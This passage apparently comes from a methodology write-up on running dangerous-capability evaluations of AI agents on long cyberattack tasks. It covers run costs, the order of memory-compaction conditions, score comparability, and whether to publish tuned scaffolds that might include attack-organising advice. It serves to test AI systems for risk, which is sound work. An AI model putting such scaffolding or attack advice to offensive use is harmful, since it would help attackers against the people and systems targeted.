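Cost is a fair objection to the full design, but a weak one for tasks that take hours. Running 71 tasks five times in each of three conditions takes 1,065 runs, or about $10,650 per model at $10 per run, plus the work on development tasks. The objection is stronger for longer attacks. A run of 100 million tokens costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 33 runs in each of three conditions would cost about $8,400, and 385 runs in each would cost about $98,000. Tasks that need billions of tokens would cost at least ten times as much per run.

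Testers can save money by running the conditions in order. If the model crosses the danger threshold with default compaction, the developer already has its answer and can skip the others. If it falls just short, the next condition to run is the best memory set-up. The condition without compaction explains a result but rarely changes a release decision, so testers can run it later or on fewer tasks.

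One objection to tuning the set-up for each model is that it makes scores hard to compare over time. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its long-running series partly for this reason, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The crossed design still gives a comparable score, because its default condition can use the same scaffold, prompt and budgets for every model. *CT0* warns against putting a best-of-several score on the same axis as a single attempt at a fixed budget. Likewise, a report should plot scores for tuned and default memory as separate lines.

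Publishing a strong scaffold could help attackers. For general memory tools this risk seems small, since attackers already have them. The risk is more serious if the tester's best set-up includes advice on organising an attack. Such advice would also make it less clear what the test measures, which is another reason to keep the set-up general.

Testers can report useful information about a set-up without publishing every detail. UK AISI kept its agent's standing instructions private because publishing them might affect later tests, but it gave their length, 144 words, and described their contents. Similarly, a tester could publish a tuned set-up's type, its score and the number of alternatives tried, and share the full version only with regulators and other evaluators. The default condition doesn't need this protection, so testers can publish all its settings.
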